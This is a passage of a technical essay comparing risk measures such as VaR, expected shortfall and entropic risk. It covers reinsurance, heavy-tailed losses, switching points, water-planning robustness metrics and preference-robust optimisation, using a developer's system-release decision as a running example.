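Skewed losses break the result even at a fixed mean. Take two independent product lines, both with a mean payoff of zero. Line A gains or loses 12 with equal probability. Line B gains 1 in 99% of cases and loses 99 in the other 1%. Their variances are 144 and 99. If both were normal with these variances, the minimum-variance rule, VaR and ES would all put 59% of the budget into line B. With the actual payoffs they disagree:

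| Rule | Share of the budget in line B |
|---|---|
| Minimum variance | 59% |
| ES at 95% | 19% |
| VaR at 95% | 100% |

If $w$ is the share in line B, the VaR is $12-13w$, because the loss of 99 is too rare to affect it. The ES is $12-3w$ while $w$ is below 0.194. Above that, it is $9.6+9.4w$, because line B's failure is then among the worst cases regardless of line A's outcome. The minimum-variance split has an ES of 15.2, compared with 11.4 for the split that minimizes ES.

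Even in finance, where the assumption is most common, the data do not support it well. *The joint distribution of stock returns is not elliptical* (2010) reports clear and systematic departures from elliptical models. The departures are in how stocks move together, so giving each stock its own heavier-tailed distribution would not fix the model. The assumption is much less plausible for a release, because elliptical payoffs are symmetric. If full release had an elliptical payoff with a mean of 84.8, a 1% chance of −1000 or worse would imply an equal chance of about 1170 or better.

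### Why a deductible is the best insurance

In insurance, the agreement depends on the price of cover and holds for almost any distribution of losses. Suppose an insurer faces a loss $X$ with a finite mean and buys reinsurance, which is insurance for insurers. The contract pays part of the loss, and the insurer keeps the rest, $R$, where $0 \le R \le X$. The premium is $1+\theta$ times the expected payout. Under a deductible contract, which actuaries call stop-loss reinsurance, the insurer keeps losses up to an amount $d$ and the reinsurer pays the excess, so the retained loss is $D=\min(X,d)$.

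Contracts with the same expected payout cost the same, so consider any alternative $R$ with $E[R]=E[D]$. For a threshold $t$ below $d$,

$$E[(R-t)_+]=E[R]-t+E[(t-R)_+]\ \ge\ E[D]-t+E[(t-X)_+]=E[(D-t)_+].$$

The inequality holds because $R$ never exceeds $X$, and the last step holds because $D$ and $X$ are equal whenever either is below $t$. For thresholds at or above $d$, the right-hand side is zero. The deductible therefore has the smallest average excess over every threshold, which is equivalent to second-order dominance. Any measure consistent with this relation ranks the deductible best among contracts with the same premium.

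Karl Borch proved the result for the variance in 1960 and Kenneth Arrow proved it for expected utility in 1963, according to *A unifying approach to constrained and unconstrained optimal reinsurance* (2018). In *Optimal Reinsurance in Relation to Ordering of Risks*, Goovaerts, Heerwaarden and Kaas (1989) showed that both results and many others follow from one ordering of the retained losses. The ordering determines the form of the contract but not the size of the deductible. Someone who ranks by the mean buys no cover if $\theta$ is positive.

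The theorem does not cover VaR, and the optimal contract under VaR depends on which contracts are allowed. Chi and Tan (2011), in *Optimal Reinsurance under VaR and CVaR Risk Measures*, minimise the risk of the retained loss plus the premium over three increasingly broad sets of contracts. Tan (2012), in slides of the same title, gives a numerical example of the simplest case, with an exponential loss of mean 1000, a loading of 20% and a 10% tail. The table below extends this example to all three sets. Without reinsurance, the 90% VaR is 2303 and the 90% ES is 3303.

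| Restriction on the contract | Best contract under VaR | Its VaR | Its ES |
|---|---|---|---|
| The payout grows at a rate that never falls | Pays everything above 182 | 1182 | 1182 |
| Neither the payout nor the retained loss falls as the loss grows | Pays the part of the loss between 182 and 2303 | 1062 | 2062 |
| The retained loss never falls as the loss grows | Pays everything above 69, but nothing if the loss exceeds 2303 | 801 | 4035 |

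Cover for the worst 10% of losses adds to the premium without lowering the VaR, so an insurer minimising VaR drops as much of it as the rules permit. The third contract pays nothing in the cases where the insurer most needs help, and the insurer's ES is worse under it than with no reinsurance. The contract would also give the insurer a reason to report a loss of 2400 as 2300.

Under ES, the contract that pays everything above 182 is best in all three sets. Raising the deductible by one unit adds one unit to the retained loss in the worst cases and saves $(1+\theta)P(X>d)$ in premium, so the best $d$ satisfies $P(X>d)=1/(1+\theta)$. The ES level does not appear in this condition, so ES at 50% and at 99% both give a deductible of 182. The deductible does depend on the loss distribution, and is 125 for the Pareto-type loss in Tan's slides, which also has a mean of 1000.

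The premium rule is questionable because reinsurers may well charge more for the most extreme losses, where they have the least data. If cover for the part of a loss above 2303 costs three times its expected payout, it is still worth buying under ES at 90%, which weights losses in that range at ten times their probability, but not under ES at 50%, which weights them at only twice their probability. Under the old premium, both measures led to identical contracts.

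Suppose the developer in the release example could buy the same kind of cover, insuring the whole disaster loss at the expected payout plus 20%. Cover for full release would cost 12 and raise the average payoff in the worst 5% of cases from −176 to 12. Cover for staged release would cost 1.8 and raise the corresponding average from −12 to 16.2. Staged release with cover would then rank first under ES at 95%, where withholding ranked first before. This result holds only if the payoffs measure the developer's money. A policy that compensates the developer does nothing for the people a disaster harms, so a scale that included their losses would show much less improvement.

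### Losses with an infinite mean

A Pareto loss with tail index $\alpha$ exceeds $x$ with probability $x^{-\alpha}$, for $x\ge1$. At $\alpha\le1$ its mean is infinite. Suppose a developer can serve all its customers with one system, or half of them with each of two unrelated systems. Each system's loss at full use is an independent Pareto variable with $\alpha=1$, and half the use brings half the loss. Conditioning on the first loss gives

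$$P\!\left(\tfrac{X_1+X_2}{2}>x\right)=\frac{1}{2x-1}+\int_1^{2x-1}\frac{dy}{y^2(2x-y)}=\frac1x+\frac{\ln(2x-1)}{2x^2}.$$

The average of two losses exceeds 10 with probability 0.115, whereas a single loss exceeds 10 with probability 0.100. Since every loss is at least 1, one loss above 19 brings the average above 10, and the probability that at least one of the two exceeds 19 is 0.102. The rest of the 0.115 comes from pairs in which neither loss exceeds 19 but their sum exceeds 20.

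The formula is larger than $1/x$ at every $x$ above 1, so spreading the customers raises the chance of exceeding every threshold. Chen, Embrechts and Wang (2022) proved this in *An unexpected stochastic dominance* for any number of independent, identically distributed Pareto losses with infinite mean and for any division of the exposure. In *Diversification and Stochastic Dominance*, Vincent (2025) introduced a class of losses that helps to explain why. For these losses, halving the exposure at most halves the chance of exceeding a threshold, while the second system adds another chance of exceeding it. With a tail index of 3, halving the exposure would cut that chance to an eighth of its original value.

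Chen, Lin and Wang (2026), in *Universal Value-at-Risk superadditivity*, name the general property that, at every level, the VaR of a set of losses' total is at least the sum of their separate VaRs. They show that independent Pareto losses have this property even when their tail indices differ, as long as none is above 1. They conclude that, for these Pareto losses, every distortion risk measure in their framework is lowest when the whole exposure is on the single least risky loss. Distortion risk measures, which include VaR and ES, are the law-invariant, monotone measures that add up exactly for losses that always rise and fall together and that assign a risk of 1 to a sure loss of 1.

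The framework requires the measure to be finite, however, which rules out ES and every other convex distortion measure for a Pareto loss with $\alpha\le1$. None of these measures can be lower than the mean, which is infinite for such a loss. VaR and other measures that give little or no weight to the far tail can still rank the two plans. Chen, Embrechts and Wang note a similar problem for risk-averse people who maximise expected utility, because their expected utility is minus infinity with one system or with two.

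The size of the effect depends on how rare the losses are. If each system has an independent 1% chance of failing, and only a failure causes a Pareto loss, then with $\alpha=1$ the chance of losing more than 10 rises from 0.1000% with one system to 0.1001% with two, so the advice against spreading is correct but hardly matters. With $\alpha=1/2$ the chance rises from 0.32% to 0.45%, which a developer would notice.

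The advice also reverses when gains, rather than losses, are heavy-tailed. *Diversification for infinite-mean Pareto models without risk aversion* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that spreading money over more independent investments with infinite-mean Pareto profits improves the whole distribution of profit. A developer funding risky research projects could therefore have good reason to fund several, even if relying on one system would be better when losses follow the same model.

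### What a cap on losses changes

Every real loss is bounded, since a company's owners can lose no more than they have invested and even the harm to society has some upper limit. Any bound makes the mean finite, so universal superadditivity fails for independent losses unless all but one are constant.

Chen, Lin and Wang prove this by averaging VaR over all levels above $p$. If the VaR of the total is at least the sum of the separate VaRs at every level, the same is true of ES. But ES always satisfies the opposite inequality, so the two sides must be equal at every level. This happens only when the losses always rise and fall together. The argument does not apply when the mean is infinite, because ES is then infinite on both sides.

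Capping each system's full-use loss in the two-system example shows what this means for the decision:

| Cap on each loss | 95% VaR, one system | 95% VaR, two systems | 95% ES, one system | 95% ES, two systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 21.7 | infinite | infinite |
| 1,000,000 | 20 | 21.7 | 236.4 | 224.8 |
| 1000 | 20 | 21.7 | 98.2 | 86.6 |

VaR at 95% favours one system in every row, while ES favours two with either cap. The advantage under ES is 11.6 in both cases, so raising the cap does not gradually shift ES towards favouring one system. The disagreement disappears only when both ES figures become infinite and ES can no longer rank the plans. VaR also favours two systems at a high enough level. With a cap of 1000, that level is about 99.8%, where the single loss passes half the cap.

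Whether the cap belongs in the model depends on whose losses count. Bankruptcy may limit the owners' loss to 1000 while the public's loss is far larger. A developer that tests its decision only on the owners' losses could get a different answer from a regulator using the same measure.

### Looking for the assumption behind an agreement

This kind of agreement can arise unintentionally in a release decision. Suppose the developer can offer the full system to any share $s$ of users, and every payoff is proportional to $s$. Staged release in the original table is different because it earns 60% of the full payoff in the good outcome but suffers only 30% of the loss in a disaster. The mean payoff is $84.8s$, the payoff at the 95% VaR is $30s$, and the average payoff in the worst 5% of cases is $-176s$. Releasing to everyone is best under the mean and VaR, and releasing to no one is best under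 ES, but a partial release is not best under any of them.

The three measures agree against partial release because harm grows in proportion to use and all three are positively homogeneous. Partial release can be best when either condition fails. The entropic measure with $\gamma=0.003$ is not positively homogeneous, and its certainty equivalent is highest at a release to about 68% of users, where it is 38.2, compared with 19.0 for a release to everyone. If the developer keeps ES but faults spread between users, so that the disaster loss is $1000s^2$, the average payoff in the worst 5% of cases becomes $24s-200s^2$, which is highest at a release to 6% of users.

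Adding more spectral measures to the original test would not have revealed either possibility, because they are all positively homogeneous. A tester who finds unexpectedly wide agreement should therefore find the step in the calculation that makes the measures agree, then repeat the test with that step's assumption changed by a plausible amount. This could mean adding skewness for a portfolio, raising the price of extreme cover for insurance, or adding a cap for very heavy tails.

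## Finding where the best option changes

When no option dominates and no special structure makes the risk measures agree, the choice depends on how much weight the decision maker gives to bad outcomes. A developer can take a family of risk measures with one adjustable parameter and find the best option at each value of that parameter. The values at which the best option changes are called switching points. They are more useful than a pass-or-fail result because people who know roughly how cautious they are can see which option suits them and how close they are to a switching point.

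### Switching points in the release example

For ES, the calculation needs only $G(t)$, the running total of quantiles from the dominance test. The option with the highest $G(t)$ has the best ES at level $1-t$. Disasters and mediocre outcomes make up 7% of cases under either kind of release, so beyond that point every further case adds a good outcome:

$$G_{\text{full}}(t)=-10+1.8+100(t-0.07)=100t-15.2,$$

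$$G_{\text{staged}}(t)=-1.5+1.3+60(t-0.07)=60t-4.4.$$

Full and staged release have equal value when $40t=10.8$, which gives $t=0.27$ and an ES level of 73%. The value of staged release falls to zero, the same as withholding, when $60t=4.4$, which gives $t=0.0733$ and an ES level of about 92.7%. When $t$ is below 0.07, withholding remains better than both kinds of release, so there are no other switching points. Full release is therefore best for ES levels below 73%, staged release between 73% and 92.7%, and withholding above 92.7%.

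Full release also drops below withholding at a level of 84.8%, but this only changes which of the two ranks second. If staged release were unavailable, the best option would change only at 84.8%.

With exponential utility, the option with the smallest $E[e^{-\gamma X}]$ has the highest certainty equivalent. Full and staged release are level when

$$0.93e^{-100\gamma}+0.06e^{-30\gamma}+0.01e^{1000\gamma}=0.93e^{-60\gamma}+0.065e^{-20\gamma}+0.005e^{300\gamma}.$$

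This has no neat solution, but trial values quickly narrow it down. At $\gamma=0.0020$ the left side is 0.8918 and the right side 0.8964, so full release is ahead. At $\gamma=0.0021$ they are 0.8918 and 0.8916, and staged release has just overtaken it. For withholding the expectation is always 1. The right side is 0.995 at $\gamma=0.0159$ and 1.011 at $\gamma=0.0160$, so the second switch is close to 0.0159. (Both equations also hold at $\gamma=0$, where every option scores 1.)

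The same procedure works for other families:

| Family and parameter | Full release best | Staged release best | Withholding best |
|---|---|---|---|
| ES, by level | below 73% | 73% to 92.7% | above 92.7% |
| VaR, by level | below 99% | 99% to 99.5% | above 99.5% |
| Mean mixed with ES at 95%, by weight on ES | below 15% | 15% to 82% | above 82% |
| Exponential utility, by $\gamma$ | below 0.0021 | 0.0021 to 0.0159 | above 0.0159 |
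| Constant relative risk aversion with starting wealth 2000, by $\eta$ | below 3.4 | 3.4 to 30 | above 30 |

In every family, the best option moves from full release to staged release and then to withholding as caution increases. So people who disagree about this release disagree mainly about how cautious to be, and switching to another formula won't settle their disagreement. VaR's switching points are one minus each of the two disaster probabilities.

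### Plotting certainty equivalents

Agricultural economists use a graphical version of this sweep to compare crops, rotations and other risky plans. Hardaker, Richardson and colleagues (2004), in *Stochastic efficiency analysis with risk aversion bounds*, call it stochastic efficiency with respect to a function. The analyst picks a form of utility function and a range of risk aversion, computes each option's certainty equivalent at many points in the range, and draws one curve per option. Options whose curves are highest somewhere in the range form the efficient set, and the analyst discards the rest. The switching points are where the highest curve changes, and a spreadsheet can find them by minimising the gap between two curves.

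An older method, stochastic dominance with respect to a function, compares options two at a time. It allows every utility function whose absolute risk aversion, $-u''(w)/u'(w)$, stays between two bounds at each level of wealth. Hardaker and Lien (2003) ran both methods on two invented problems in an earlier working paper, *Stochastic Efficiency Analysis With Risk Aversion Bounds*. The first problem had four options with mean outcomes from about 122 to 154. Option B had the highest mean but outcomes as low as 50, while option A never fell below 100. Pairwise comparison kept A, B and a third option, C. The certainty-equivalent plot kept only A and B, with the best option changing at a risk aversion of 0.0085. Pairwise comparison kept C because neither A nor B beat it over the whole range of risk aversion, although at least one of them beat it at each value. The second problem had six crop rotations.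 Pairwise comparison kept three and the plot kept two, with the best option changing at 0.0033.

The plot gives a smaller set because it assumes one formula for how risk aversion varies with wealth, whereas the pairwise method allows any variation within the bounds. Someone inside the bounds whose risk aversion varies differently might still prefer C. *Stochastic efficiency analysis with risk aversion bounds* (Meyer, Richardson and Schumann, 2009) corrects the 2004 article, which Richardson and Schumann had co-written. It is therefore sensible to draw the plot for more than one utility function. Hardaker and Lien replaced exponential utility with constant relative risk aversion in their first problem. The efficient set stayed the same, and the point where the best option changes moved from a relative risk aversion of about 1.27 to 1.13.

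In the release example, staged release is best under any utility function whose absolute risk aversion stays between the exponential switching points, 0.0021 and 0.0159, over the whole range of payoffs. The developer with a starting wealth of 1200 and $\eta=3$ is an example, since its risk aversion runs from 0.0023 after a good outcome to 0.015 after a disaster. Full release is more likely than staged release to end below any payoff under 20, and never more likely to end below a higher one, so their cumulative probability curves cross only once. A utility function $v$ whose risk aversion is at least 0.0021 at every payoff can be rescaled to have the same slope at 20 as exponential utility with $\gamma=0.0021$. Then $v$ is at least as steep as the exponential below 20, where full release does worse, and no steeper above 20, where it does better. Since the exponential already favours staged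 release, $v$ must favour it too. The same argument works for staged release against withholding, with the crossing at zero.

If the curves crossed several times, one formula could not stand in for the others in this way.

### Which attitudes are plausible

The width of the interval over which an option is best depends on how the parameter is written, so the option with the widest interval is not necessarily the most robust. Full release is best over 73% of all ES levels. But each level $p$ can also be written as $1/(1-p)$, the largest factor by which ES may multiply a case's probability. Full release is then best for factors from 1 to 3.7, staged release from 3.7 to 13.6, and withholding beyond that. On a scale from 1 to 100, full release covers less than 3% and withholding covers 87%.

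An interval matters only if it contains attitudes that someone involved in the decision might actually hold. One way to find out is to turn the switching points into a question about simple gambles. Offer the developer an even chance of gaining $x$ or losing $x/2$, and raise $x$ until the developer refuses. Under exponential utility, the developer is indifferent when

$$\tfrac12 e^{-\gamma x}+\tfrac12 e^{\gamma x/2}=1.$$

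Substituting $y=e^{\gamma x/2}$ turns this into $(y-1)(y^2-y-1)=0$. The relevant root is $y=1.618$, so $x=0.962/\gamma$. At the first switching point, $x$ is about 459, and at the second it is about 60. A developer who would accept an even chance of gaining 459 or losing 230 should release fully, and one who would refuse an even chance of gaining 60 or losing 30 should withhold. If the largest such bet a developer would accept is a gain of 200 against a loss of 100, their $\gamma$ is about 0.005, well inside the range for staged release.

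For their first example, Hardaker and Lien took a relative risk aversion of roughly 0.1 to 4 as the relevant range. A developer with a starting wealth of 2000 switches from full to staged release at 3.4, inside this range, but would withhold only above 30, so we can rule out withholding even though the interval where it is best has no upper limit. With a starting wealth of 1200, the switches come at about 1.5 and 17, so staged release is best over most of the range. However, we can infer little from a developer's finances about the risk attitudes of people outside the company whom a disaster would harm.

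Attitudes to risk can also change. A lake operator may become more cautious after a flood, or a developer after an incident with an earlier system. If the current attitude is close to a switching point, a small shift is enough to reverse the decision.

The switching points also depend on the probabilities. Let $q$ be the chance of disaster under full release, with any change in $q$ offset by the chance of a good outcome. Full and staged release are then equally good at a worst share of $t=27.5q-0.005$. If $q$ is 2% rather than 1%, the first ES switch falls from 73% to 45.5%, and if $q$ is 0.5%, it rises to about 86.8%. At ES levels between 45.5% and 86.8%, the better option therefore depends on $q$, which the developer may know only to within a factor of two.

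### Decisions taken in several steps

A release usually involves several decisions. A developer may start with a small group, watch for faults, and then expand or withdraw. The developer must therefore choose a policy, a rule that gives an action for every situation at every step. The number of possible policies quickly becomes too large to draw a curve for each.

The entropic measure keeps decisions over several years manageable. Suppose the developer chooses among the three options in each of two years, and outcomes in the two years are independent. If the first-year payoff is $X_1$, the second-year calculation for every option is multiplied by the same factor, $e^{-\gamma X_1}$, so the options keep the same order. The developer can solve the second year first and then the first year, and the switching points are 0.0021 and 0.0159 in both. This method does not work for ES of the two-year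 total, because whether a second-year outcome belongs among the worst 5% of totals depends on the first-year payoff. The best policy may then depend on accumulated payoffs, which makes the calculation much larger.

Marthe, Bounan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Risk-sensitive Planning via Entropic Risk Measures*, developed an algorithm that finds every optimal policy across the range of $\gamma$, up to a chosen accuracy. They prove that problems with finitely many states, actions and steps have finitely many optimal policies, each of which is best on a finite number of intervals of $\gamma$. A policy can be best on more than one interval, so a policy that is best at both ends of a range may not be best in between.

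The algorithm works backwards from the last step and avoids checking every value of $\gamma$. At each value it tries, it uses the gap between the best action and the next best to calculate how far it can jump without the best action changing. If an option's payoffs span $R$ units, its certainty equivalent falls by at most $R^2/8$ for each unit increase in $\gamma$. In the release example, full release leads by 20.7 at $\gamma=0.001$, and its payoffs span 1100 units, so no switch can occur within $8\times20.7/1100^2\approx0.00014$. This bound is cautious, since the true switch is about eight times further away, but a jump of this size cannot skip a change. Near a switching point, the gap shrinks towards zero and the algorithm moves in small fixed steps instead.

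Marthe and colleagues tested it on a shop that holds up to 10 units of one product and decides how many to order in each of 10 periods, while demand varies at random. They found 20 optimal policies, but a switch from one to the next may change very little. They proved that, for problems with randomly drawn rewards and transition probabilities, each switch almost surely changes only one action in one situation at one step. Many such switches could occur without changing what a developer should do today, so a sweep over policies should report separately the values at which the first action changes.

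With the 20 policies in hand, they evaluated VaR, ES and the probability of low earnings for each and picked the best, without running the algorithm again:

| Way of choosing the policy | Average return in the worst 5% | Average return in the worst 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Best of the 20 policies | 32.54 | 35.56 |
| Highest mean | 31.45 | 34.68 |
| ES applied again at every step | 30.00 | 33.80 |

The gain over maximising the mean is about 3%, but it is larger for rare failures. The chance of earning less than a quarter of the highest attainable mean was 11.1 in 100,000 under the policy with the highest mean, and 1.3 in 100,000 under the best of the 20. A policy that also depends on earnings so far cut the chance by another factor of about 20, to 0.06 in 100,000. The entropic policies are a good shortlist, but they can omit the option that someone worried about a specific threshold would want.

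The shop's losses are also bounded. For a Pareto loss with any tail index, the entropic measure is infinite at every positive $\gamma$, so a sweep over positive $\gamma$ cannot distinguish between options that all have such losses.

### Evidence from water management

The best measurements of how often the choice of metric matters come from water planning. Water planners often have many climate scenarios and no agreed probabilities for them, so their robustness metrics score a plan directly across the scenarios. McPhail and colleagues describe each metric as three choices. The planner first decides what to record in each scenario: the plan's performance, its regret (the shortfall from the best plan in that scenario), or whether it meets a requirement. The planner then selects scenarios, such as the worst one, the worse half or all of them, and finally combines the selected values, such as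 by averaging them or measuring their spread. ES at 95% fits this scheme if one records the loss, selects the worst 5% of cases and takes the average.

They compared ten metrics, two at a time, in three cases. The first was the water supply of southern Adelaide in Australia, with 72 plans and 125 scenarios. Lake Como in Italy, where the operator has to balance floods on the shore against water for irrigation, had 19 operating policies and 28 scenarios. The Waas, a hypothetical river modelled on part of the Rhine delta, had 11 flood plans and 3,000 scenarios. For each pair of metrics, they counted the percentage of pairs of plans that both metrics ranked the same way. Agreement ranged from 6% to 100%. Some of the comparisons were:

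| Metrics compared | Adelaide, supply | Como, floods | Como, irrigation | Waas, damage | Waas, casualties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average and mean-variance | 100% | 96% | 95% | 98% | 100% |
| Largest regret and 90th-percentile regret | 97% | 97% | 96% | 98% | 96% |
| Worst case and average | 41% | 95% | 90% | 98% | 100% |
| Worst case and best case | 49% | 49% | 68% | 95% | 82% |
| Largest regret and undesirable deviations | 63% | 97% | 6% | 87% | 89% |
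| Average and peakedness | 9% | 45% | 24% | 40% | 47% |

The method of combining values made the most difference of the three choices. Peakedness, which describes the shape of the distribution rather than how good the outcomes are, gave different results from almost every other measure. The selection of scenarios could also matter, as comparing the best and worst cases shows for Adelaide and for floods at Lake Como.

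Much of the agreement between metrics comes from the plans being compared. For flood damage on the Waas, even the most optimistic and most pessimistic metrics agree on 95% of pairs. This can happen only if the plan that does better in good scenarios usually does better in bad ones too, so the choice of metric hardly matters. In Adelaide, the worst-case metric's agreement with the average is low because many plans had a reliability of zero in their worst scenario. The worst-case metric scored those plans as equal, while the average could still separate them. These ties count as disagreement, although the two metrics don't rank the plans in opposite orders.

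A high percentage of agreement also doesn't guarantee that two metrics lead to the same decision. Eleven plans form 55 pairs, so 98% agreement leaves one pair in the opposite order. If that pair contains the two best plans, the metrics rank different plans first. Adding a few obviously bad plans to the list would raise the agreement without making the choice among the good ones any more secure.

"Undesirable deviations" measures how far a plan falls below its own median in the worse half of scenarios. For irrigation at Lake Como, it ranked the policies in nearly the reverse of their order by largest regret. McPhail and colleagues attribute its disagreements there to reduced snowmelt, which affects the policies unevenly across scenarios. But the metric has a more basic fault, which is that it ignores how good or bad the median itself is. In the release example, the average shortfall below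 the median is 15.2 for full release, 4.4 for staged release and 0 for withholding, but it would also be 0 for an option that was certain to lose 500. The metric therefore fails the monotonicity requirement, and its disagreement with other metrics is not evidence about reasonable attitudes to risk.

Huang, Sangiorgio and colleagues (2025), in *Solving the robustness puzzle*, compared two ways of choosing a robust policy, using six robustness metrics. One approach found good policies for each scenario separately and then selected the most robust among them. The other searched directly for the policy with the best robustness score. They tested both on a proposed dam on the Adelaide River in northern Australia and on Lake Como, using similar scenarios for 2030–2039 and more diverse ones for 2080–2089. Each set had 15 scenarios for the dam and nine for the lake.

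When Huang and colleagues minimised undesirable deviations directly at the dam, the resulting policy left demand unmet on almost every day in every scenario. It scored well on the metric because its performance was consistent, but it was useless as a water supply policy. Optimising mean-variance directly also worsened the water supply. Selecting from policies that already worked well in some scenario largely prevented this. Huang and colleagues recommend reserving both metrics for evaluating finished plans and using the average, the worst case or a mixture of best and worst cases as the objective. For the dam, direct optimisation and selection gave similar robustness scores under most metrics when the scenarios were similar, but the scores differed more when the scenarios were diverse.

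The figures from McPhail and colleagues show more agreement if one sets aside the four metrics that depend on spread or shape (mean-variance, undesirable deviations, skewness and peakedness). Apart from comparisons with the best case, and with the worst case in Adelaide, the remaining metrics agree on at least 84% of pairs in every case. Planners can still look at spread, but *How robust is a robust policy?* (2016) recommends treating it separately from the mean, having found that this gives valuable information about the trade-off between them. Planners would then see at once if a very consistent plan had a terrible average.

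### Choosing what to test

Adding more measures to a test adds little if they are nearly the same. In the release example, withholding is the better option under ES at 93%, 95%, 97.5% and 99%, and under every weighted average of the four, but these measures are all cautious in much the same way. Similarly, the two regret metrics in the water cases agree on at least 96% of pairs. A better test includes measures that treat the tail differently, which the tester can check by comparing how much weight each gives to a disaster.

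Testing a single level of each measure can also miss an option, even when the measures seem varied. Staged release is best under ES at 90%, but not under the mean, VaR at 95% or ES at 95%. A developer who tested only those three would conclude that the choice was between full release and withholding. Testing several levels can still miss staged release, as 50%, 70% and 95% do here. Where the switching points can be calculated exactly, as they can for ES with a table of outcomes, the developer should do so rather than rely on a grid of levels.

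Counting how many measures favour each option is no better, because the result depends on which measures someone chose to list. Of the mean, VaR at 95% and ES at 95%, two favour full release and one favours withholding. If ES at 97.5% and 99% are added, three of the five favour withholding.

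## Choosing when the measures disagree

Switching points show how cautious a person must be to prefer each option. A developer still has to decide even if it is unsure how cautious it is or its directors disagree about how cautious to be. It can apply a rule to the whole family of measures, or narrow the family first by asking questions about simple gambles.

### Worst value, largest regret and no ranking

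A developer might compare options under three measures: the mean, ES at 80% and ES at 95%. An option's score under each measure is the sure payoff that is equally good under that measure, so all the scores are in the same unit and the developer can compare them. An option's worst value is its lowest score across the three measures. Its regret under a measure is the best option's score under that measure minus its own.

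| Option | Mean | Average in the worst 20% | Average in the worst 5% | Worst value | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full release | 84.8 | 24 | −176 | −176 | 176 |
| Staged release | 55.6 | 38 | −12 | −12 | 29.2 |
| Withholding | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 84.8 |

The worst-value rule picks the option with the highest worst value, which here is withholding. Minimax regret picks the option with the smallest maximum regret, which is staged release. Its maximum regret is 29.2, if the mean is the right measure and full release would have been better. Withholding has a regret of 84.8 in that case, and full release has a regret of 176 if ES at 95% is the right measure.

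The choice of family can determine the result under both rules. The average payoff in the worst cases never rises as the share of cases shrinks, so with a family of ES levels, the worst-value rule is the same as ranking by the highest level. The mean and ES at 80% therefore had no influence on the choice above. Minimax regret uses the other measures, but it also depends on the most cautious one. Adding ES at 99% gives regrets of 1000, 140 and 0 under that measure. The largest regrets become 1000, 140 and 84.8, which makes withholding the minimax-regret choice.

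| Family | Choice by worst value | Choice by largest regret |
|---|---|---|
| Mean, ES at 80% | Staged release | Full release |
| Mean, ES at 80% and 95% | Withholding | Staged release |
| Mean, ES at 80%, 95% and 99% | Withholding | Withholding |

If the family of risk measures runs from the mean to some highest ES level, the minimax-regret choice changes from staged release to withholding when that level passes about 98.5%, and few people could say whether their highest level is 98% or 99%.

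A second weakness of minimax regret is that adding or removing an option nobody would choose can change the decision. Suppose the most cautious measure is ES at 98%. The largest regrets are then 485 for full release, 60 for staged release and 84.8 for withholding, so the developer releases in stages. If a regulator now forbids full release, the best mean still available is 55.6, and the largest regret of withholding drops to 55.6. The largest regret of staged release is still 60, so the developer withholds instead. This cannot happen under the worst-value rule, which scores each option separately.

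Regrets also need a common scale. Wu and Xu (2022), in *Preference Robust Modified Optimized Certainty Equivalent*, point out that a utility function $u$ and the function $100u$ represent the same preferences. If the family includes a utility function, multiplying that function by 100 multiplies its regrets by 100, which can change the decision. A developer can avoid this by converting every expected utility to a certainty equivalent before comparing.

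The remaining rule ranks one option above another only when every measure in the family does. With all three measures in the family, no option ranks above another, so the rule eliminates none of the three. With only the mean and ES at 80%, both kinds of release rank above withholding, but neither ranks above the other. *Incomplete Preferences Under Uncertainty* (2012) distinguishes indecision about tastes, where there is one probability distribution but several utility functions, from indecision about beliefs, where the probabilities are in doubt. The release example is a case of indecision about tastes.

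Leaving options unranked is honest, but it does little to prevent losses over a series of decisions. A developer that is withholding may switch to preparing a full release, since the two are unranked. It may then cancel at a loss of 5, since full release and a sure loss of 5 are also unranked. Each step was permissible, yet the developer ends up with −5 instead of 0, which is worse under every measure. To prevent this, it has to remember what it gave up earlier and refuse any sequence that ends with something worse.

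### Preference-robust optimisation

All of these rules work better with a smaller family. Preference-robust optimisation builds the family from the preferences the decision maker is willing to state, then applies the worst-value rule to it. Armbruster and Delage developed this method for utility functions in *Decision Making Under Uncertainty When Preference Information Is Incomplete* (2015). They consider every utility function that meets stated criteria, such as being risk-averse or ranking one named lottery above another. If risk aversion is the only criterion, the family is the one that defines second-order dominance. Each answer the decision maker gives about a pair of lotteries then removes some of its members.

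Delage and Li narrow a family of convex risk measures in the same way. The decision maker accepts monotonicity, convexity and cash invariance, and optionally law invariance and positive homogeneity, and then compares pairs of gambles. In the simplest case, one option in each pair is a sure payoff of zero, so each answer identifies a gamble $W_k$ that the decision maker would accept.

The axioms extend these few answers to other gambles. By convexity, any weighted average of acceptable gambles and zero is acceptable. By monotonicity, so is anything that pays at least as much as such an average in every outcome. The most pessimistic measure consistent with the answers accepts these gambles and no others. By cash invariance, the risk of an option $Z$ is the smallest sure amount $t$ that would make it acceptable:

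$$\min_{t,\theta}\ t\quad\text{subject to}\quad Z(\omega)+t\ \ge\ \sum_k\theta_k W_k(\omega)\ \text{ for every outcome }\omega,\qquad \sum_k\theta_k\le 1,\quad \theta_k\ge 0.$$

This is a linear program, which standard software solves quickly even though the family contains infinitely many measures.

Suppose the developer would accept a contract with one large customer that pays 60 in the good outcome and 20 in the mediocre one, and loses 500 in the disaster. Full release has the same three outcomes, so comparing it with the contract requires no probabilities. Without this information about the developer, the most pessimistic risk of full release was its largest loss, 1000. Adding 500 to each payoff of full release gives 600, 530 and −500, which are at least as good as the contract's payoffs in every outcome, so the most pessimistic risk falls to 500.

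If the developer also accepts positive homogeneity, any multiple of the contract is acceptable too, and the condition $\sum_k\theta_k\le1$ no longer applies. The optimal multiple is then about 1.96, which loses 982 in the disaster, and the risk of full release falls to 17.9. The developer's answer about a single contract is then nearly enough to approve full release, which strengthens Föllmer and Weber's doubts about this axiom.

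When the answers are comparisons between two risky gambles, neither gamble has a known risk level. Delage and Li first solve a linear program that assigns every gamble in the interview the highest risk level consistent with the answers. These maxima can all hold at once, so a single measure is the most pessimistic for every option. A second program then finds the best option under that measure. The first program is larger, but the adviser needs to solve it only once after the interview. If the options or market data change, only the second needs to be rerun.

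This method adopts the most pessimistic measure in the family rather than a compromise between the candidates. It guarantees that the chosen option is no riskier than the best sure payoff available, by the decision maker's true measure, whatever that is. In the release example the sure payoff is withholding, so a developer using this method releases only if, under every remaining measure, some release scores at least as well as withholding. Withholding is therefore the default, and the guarantee loses its value if withholding has risks of its own.

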